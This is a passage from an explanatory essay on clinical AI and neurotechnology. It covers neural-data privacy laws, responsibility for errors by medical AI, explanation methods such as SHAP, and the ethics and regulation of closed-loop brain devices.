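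The main objection is that existing law is enough, or would be if governments enforced it. This is fairly convincing in Europe, where draft guidelines from the Council of Europe say that processing neural data will often fall under the "special categories" in its data protection treaty, which already require extra safeguards. Anti-discrimination laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act also help, since the Act protects workers whose employer treats them as disabled, even mistakenly. It is less clear that the Act protects a healthy person whose scan merely predicts dementia in ten years, and an accurate model could do the most damage in that situation.

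The privacy scholar Daniel Solove raises a different objection in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026). He accepts that protecting neural data is necessary but argues that it is far from enough, because companies can learn so much about the mind from other data. Ienca's smartphone example supports this argument.

UNESCO's member states partly addressed this problem when they adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, the recommendation covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. UNESCO asks governments to keep neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary and to stop employers from passing on workers' data without the workers' explicit approval. It also calls for access regardless of income or location, which was Ienca's concern. But the recommendation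 is not legally binding. Its examples of mental states are emotions and levels of consciousness, so a forecast of dementia from typing speed might not be covered.

Five American states had passed binding laws by July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September. Several of these laws have the gap that Solove describes. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) notes that California's excludes information that a company infers from non-neural sources. Connecticut's covers only measurements of the central nervous system, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. Neither definition would include the dementia prediction from a phone, though other privacy rules might cover it.

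Delaware's law comes closer to closing the gap. WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026) explains that from January 2027 "sensitive data" will include neural data and inferences that reveal certain other sensitive facts. Companies will need consent, may process the data only as far as necessary and proportionate, and will face tight limits on selling it. California's legislature passed a similar ban on sales, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026, calling it "a step too far".

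Most of these rules govern the collection, use and sale of data, and many depend on consent. Consent is weak protection at work, where a person may feel unable to refuse a headband that monitors fatigue. Vermont's *H.814* (Vermont Legislature, 2026) goes a little further, recognising a right to nondiscrimination in neurotechnology as well as a right to mental privacy. Johnson reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) that companies, lawmakers and unions in California were still contesting the use of brain data in August 2026.

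## Who should decide, and who answers for mistakes?

Privacy laws limit who may use a prediction about someone's brain, but they don't settle who is responsible when a hospital uses one properly and it turns out to be wrong. Responsibility depends largely on the model's role. In decision support, a clinician considers the model's output and makes the decision. An autonomous model acts without anyone's approval.

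Surianarayanan and colleagues listed this choice as an open dilemma in 2023. By 2026, specialists in several fields favoured decision support. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology wants AI to augment experts, not replace them, according to Shahrizaila and Brinkmann's discussion of its position statement. Two 2026 reviews, *Beyond the Black Box* on neurosurgery and *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, take the same view. The intensive care review adds that there is still no definitive evidence that such systems help patients survive.

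The case for autonomous tools is strongest in hospitals with no specialist, where there may be nobody else to do the work. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann accept that such tools might be useful there. But they also describe rural hospitals where old equipment and electrical interference can make recordings look very different from those that developers use for training.

A specialist's approval protects patients only if the specialist really checks the model's answer. Suppose a model and a doctor each miss 10 percent of seizures, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor reads every recording independently and acts when either of them finds a seizure, together they miss only 1 percent, though with more false alarms. If the doctor simply confirms the model's answer, they miss 10 percent, the same as the model alone.

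Shahrizaila and Brinkmann worry that this automation bias is already spreading, with clinicians accepting AI reports instead of studying the raw recordings. Trainees may then never learn to read difficult cases, or may learn the program's mistakes as correct. They also list a trial in nerve and muscle testing that randomly assigned 200 patients to interpretation by a doctor alone or by a doctor with AI. It found no difference, so adding AI doesn't automatically improve a doctor's interpretation.

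### One false alarm

Suppose a program in an intensive care unit reads an unconscious patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reports a seizure, but the pattern came from electrical interference. A doctor gives an anti-seizure drug, and the patient's blood pressure falls dangerously.

The developer could have trained the program on more kinds of equipment. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann warn that a model trained on one manufacturer's amplifiers may fail on another's because of small differences in sampling rates or filters. The developer could also have stated which equipment it had tested, but it couldn't have known about the interference in this ward.

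The hospital was better placed to find that out. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann suggest keeping a library of recordings with known answers and regularly running them through the program. If the hospital had done this with normal recordings from this ward, it would probably have discovered the false alarms before they harmed anyone.

The doctor could have looked at the raw recording, but that takes skill, and the hospital may have bought the program because nobody on the night shift can read one. The patient could not have done anything. Even patients who are awake may not know that a program was involved, because guidelines differ on whether doctors must tell them. If a patient objects, the hospital may be unable to separate the tool from its normal workflow.

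The developer can now blame the interference, the hospital can point to the regulator's clearance, and the doctor can cite the program's good record. This is the same accountability gap that Kellmeyer describes, but it involves more parties than his example of the robot and the spilled tea.

Heinrichs and Eickhoff (2020), in *Your evidence?*, explain why the doctor's position is especially awkward. Normally she would set out the evidence for her decision, and other experts would judge whether she had missed something obvious. They can't fully judge that if the evidence is a score from a program that nobody can interpret. But she would also be blamed if she ignored a correct alarm.

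In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) asked 40 people at one NHS trust in England's West Midlands about such cases, 25 in individual interviews and 15 in focus groups. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. At least 11 must have held both views, so many staff seem to want clinicians to bear most of the responsibility but not all of it. "I'm the one signing the treatment orders," one doctor said, before asking how much blame should fall on the developers.

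These numbers are weak evidence of neurologists' views. The sample included only six doctors, and 17 of the 28 clinicians were scientists or technicians of the kind who work in hospital laboratories. The trust had invited 58 people, and those who agreed to take part may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

Sharing responsibility makes more sense than making the clinician answer for everything, even though the latter is simple and gives the patient somebody to hold responsible. In the false alarm example, the developer and the hospital had better opportunities to prevent the mistake, and they have less reason to do so if the doctor takes all the blame. But responsibility can be shared sensibly only if somebody keeps the records needed to divide it. One administrator told Nouis and colleagues that staff log every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrides it. Clinicians at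 the trust worried that such logs aren't used in its investigations of serious incidents.

### What an explanation can reveal

Some models are easy to explain. In the earlier formula for an artificial neuron, each measurement contributes its value times its weight, so anyone can see what raised or lowered the score. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, is also fairly easy to follow. A deep network often has millions of weights, and no single one has a meaning a doctor would recognise.

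Fellous, Sapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroscience*, say that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Heinrichs and Eickhoff agree, but only where there are enough training data for complex models to outperform simple ones. Brain imaging studies are often too small for that, and simple models do well in them. So in much of clinical neuroscience, choosing a model that people can understand may reduce accuracy only slightly.

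Researchers have developed methods that explain a complex model's result afterwards. One kind gives each input a feature-importance score. Suppose a model outputs a 90 percent risk of epilepsy when an EEG has both sharp spikes and unusually slow background activity, and a 10 percent risk otherwise. If each feature appears in half of all recordings, independently of the other, the average output is 30 percent. For a patient with both features, the model outputs 90 percent.

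A popular method called SHAP divides the 60-point difference between this patient and the average. It considers the features one at a time, in every possible order:

| Order | Expected risk at each step | Spikes add | Slow activity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes first | 30% → 50% → 90% | 20 points | 40 points |
| Slow activity first | 30% → 50% → 90% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Average | | 30 points | 30 points |

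The scores correctly show that both features mattered equally. But a doctor could easily conclude that, without the slow activity, the patient's risk would be 60 percent. The model would give 10 percent, because it needs both features. Heinrichs and Eickhoff make the general point that such methods show which data contributed to a result, but usually not how the data worked together.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but it doesn't show why they did. If the brightest area is a label in the corner of the scan, the developer learns that the model used a shortcut. If it is the hippocampus, the doctor learns that this region mattered, but not whether the model responded to shrinkage or to blurring from the patient's movement, so the map can look just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

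### Are reasons or test results more important?

Heinrichs and Eickhoff argue that doctors need reasons they can assess. In their view, people who make a claim take responsibility for defending it when others ask. Suppose a model gives a patient a high risk score for Parkinson's disease, but the patient's MRI scan, laboratory tests and history don't support it. A doctor who knew the reasons for the score could ask whether the results really conflict and, if so, which one is probably mistaken. She can't do that with the score alone. Heinrichs and Eickhoff think regulators should require some explainability before approving a medical model, though they don't want to ban opaque models.

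Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false reassurance and that testing matters more. The SHAP example shows how this could happen, since the scores look precise and readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from them. Medicine has also long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, such as deep brain stimulation.

A doctor can weigh even an unexplained result against other evidence if she knows its error rates. In the earlier example, the test raised the probability of disease from 2 percent to about 16 percent. That calculation didn't depend on how the test worked, but it did assume that the error rates applied to the patient. The doctor also needs to know whether the model's evidence is new. If the model used the same MRI scan she has already read, treating its result as separate evidence would count the scan twice. So Heinrichs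 and Eickhoff are right that a good track record is sometimes not enough.

Clinicians seem to care more about results than about how the AI works. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Only three spontaneously showed interest in formal explanation methods, while 11 were concerned about the output, especially its safety and benefit to patients. Some also wanted to know whether the training data included patients like their own.

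One interview contains a good argument for explanations. A clinician described a model that relied on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the finding, but the clinician recognised that the hormone level merely showed which patients had received a drug given only to the very sick. Spotting the problem required someone with medical knowledge to see which variable the model was using.

The clinicians also tended to trust a model when its output matched their "gut feeling". That is risky, because the model is most useful when it is right and they are wrong. Testing should come first, since no explanation of a single result can show how often a model fails. Explanations can then help show why it fails.

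Patil and Heinrichs, in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, suggest a different kind of check for models that nobody can explain. A network that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan could also predict the patient's age and sex, which the doctor already knows. If it gets those wrong, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Heinrichs co-wrote the earlier argument for explainability, and he and Patil now accept that it may be impossible to explain the most complex systems.

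The proposal works only if mistakes about a patient's sex and diagnosis tend to occur together. Suppose a model makes the wrong diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 scans, mostly because the scans are blurred. It also gets the patient's sex wrong for 50 of those 100, but for only 45 of the other 900. The chance of a wrong diagnosis is then 50 in 95, or about 53 percent, when the sex is wrong, and 50 in 905, or about 6 percent, when it is right. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the chance would be 10 percent either way, and checking the sex would not help to identify wrong diagnoses.

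Patil and Heinrichs report no experiment, and they admit that suitable checks are hard to choose and that the extra tasks could make the main prediction less accurate. Their hope that predicting sex would protect against sex bias is doubtful, because that task trains the network to recognise the characteristic that Achara and colleagues' models appeared to use as a shortcut. Patil and Heinrichs's other idea, training a network so that it can't predict a misleading characteristic, seems safer in such cases.

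### When a device adjusts the brain

Nobody can approve every adjustment that a closed-loop device makes to its own stimulation. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*. In Parkinson's disease, a device can use electrodes deep in the brain to track a rhythm called beta activity and adjust its stimulation in response. In epilepsy, an implant that American regulators have approved detects abnormal activity and stimulates the brain to prevent a seizure. Doctors can set limits in advance, and seven of the 20 clinicians whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed stressed the need for clear ones. A device that acts at the wrong moment could be dangerous if, for example, the patient is driving.

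These devices also raise the question of cognitive liberty, which includes the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it, as IEEE Brain's *Brain Machine Interfaces, Artificial Intelligence and Neurorights* explains. Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed cognitive liberty in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* as one of four new rights, along with mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Ienca's 2021 paper *On Neurorights* describes psychological continuity as protection from changes that others make to a person's identity or mental life without consent.

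Patients agree to an implant once, but it may then make thousands of adjustments that they don't notice. If a device for depression improves a patient's mood, she may wonder which of her feelings are her own. If she later decides to keep the device, she makes that decision under its influence.

Antidepressants and untreated depression raise the same difficulty. A seizure also takes away a person's control, so a device that prevents seizures may increase cognitive liberty. The device also raises a new difficulty because it keeps changing the treatment in response to signals the patient can't see. Consent should therefore cover the range of changes the device may make, and doctors should discuss it with the patient again after the operation.

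Haag and colleagues, who include Ienca, examined whether clinical researchers address such questions. Their scoping review, a survey of the published research on a topic, covered 66 peer-reviewed studies of closed-loop devices in people. They recorded where each study discussed ethical issues and in how much depth. Only one contained a dedicated ethical assessment. When the others used ethical language, they mostly reported that an ethics committee had approved the study or that the researchers had followed regulations.

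Safety received much more attention, with 56 studies addressing side effects. Only nine measured patients' quality of life before treatment and 15 afterwards. Seventeen examined memory, but none investigated whether the device affected patients' sense of identity.

Researchers whose papers lack an ethics section may still have discussed ethics with patients or in unpublished documents. The 66 studies also overlap, and three of them appear to list the same 256 epilepsy patients. The lack of data on identity is harder to excuse, because researchers can't find an effect they don't look for. The review also provides little evidence about psychiatry, where worries about mood and identity are probably greatest, because only one of the studies involved people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

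Four papers reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people with epilepsy implants. In one, 9.8 percent of participants were affected, most of whom had a history of depression. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the device contributed. A controlled trial found no significant difference between patients given stimulation and those given a sham treatment. This is somewhat reassuring, but a trial can easily miss a small increase in a rare event. Haag and colleagues want journals and regulators to adopt standard templates for reporting ethical issues. The templates would help most if they required researchers to measure quality of life and identity as well as describe their principles.

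### What the law requires

Ienca and Ignatiadis don't name specific safeguards in their abstract. Ienca's earlier work with Andorno looked to human rights for safeguards. The duties that now apply to medical AI come mostly from product regulation, which focuses more on testing and monitoring than on a patient's freedom of mind.

The EU has the stricter rules. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann explain that most medical AI falls into the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. An independent body must assess the product, and the developer must manage its data properly, tell users about its limitations and monitor it after sale. The product must also meet the EU's separate rules for medical devices. Article 26 of the Act requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. In the false alarm example, these rules would help investigators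 find out what the developer had disclosed and what the hospital had checked.

Shahrizaila and Brinkmann gave August 2027 as the deadline for full compliance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2028 at the latest.

Under the preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people should be able to obtain human intervention and an explanation when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. Heinrichs and Eickhoff note that legal scholars disagree on whether this creates a real right to an explanation. The preamble also offers little to a patient whose doctor makes the final decision, even if the doctor nearly always follows the model.

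In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several programs that interpret EEGs. Its guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer specifies how it will monitor a model and what would cause it to update or rebuild the model. An update can make the model's error rates differ from those measured in the original tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a risk framework with advice on assigning responsibility, identifying risks, measuring performance and responding to errors. The framework is voluntary and sets no tests or acceptable error rates, so a hospital has to choose its own.

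None of this fully settles who pays when a patient is harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective program without proving that the developer was negligent. Claims against doctors still depend on malpractice law, which Shahrizaila and Brinkmann say has not kept up with clinical AI. A court may have to decide whether a doctor acted reasonably in following or rejecting a result that nobody could explain.
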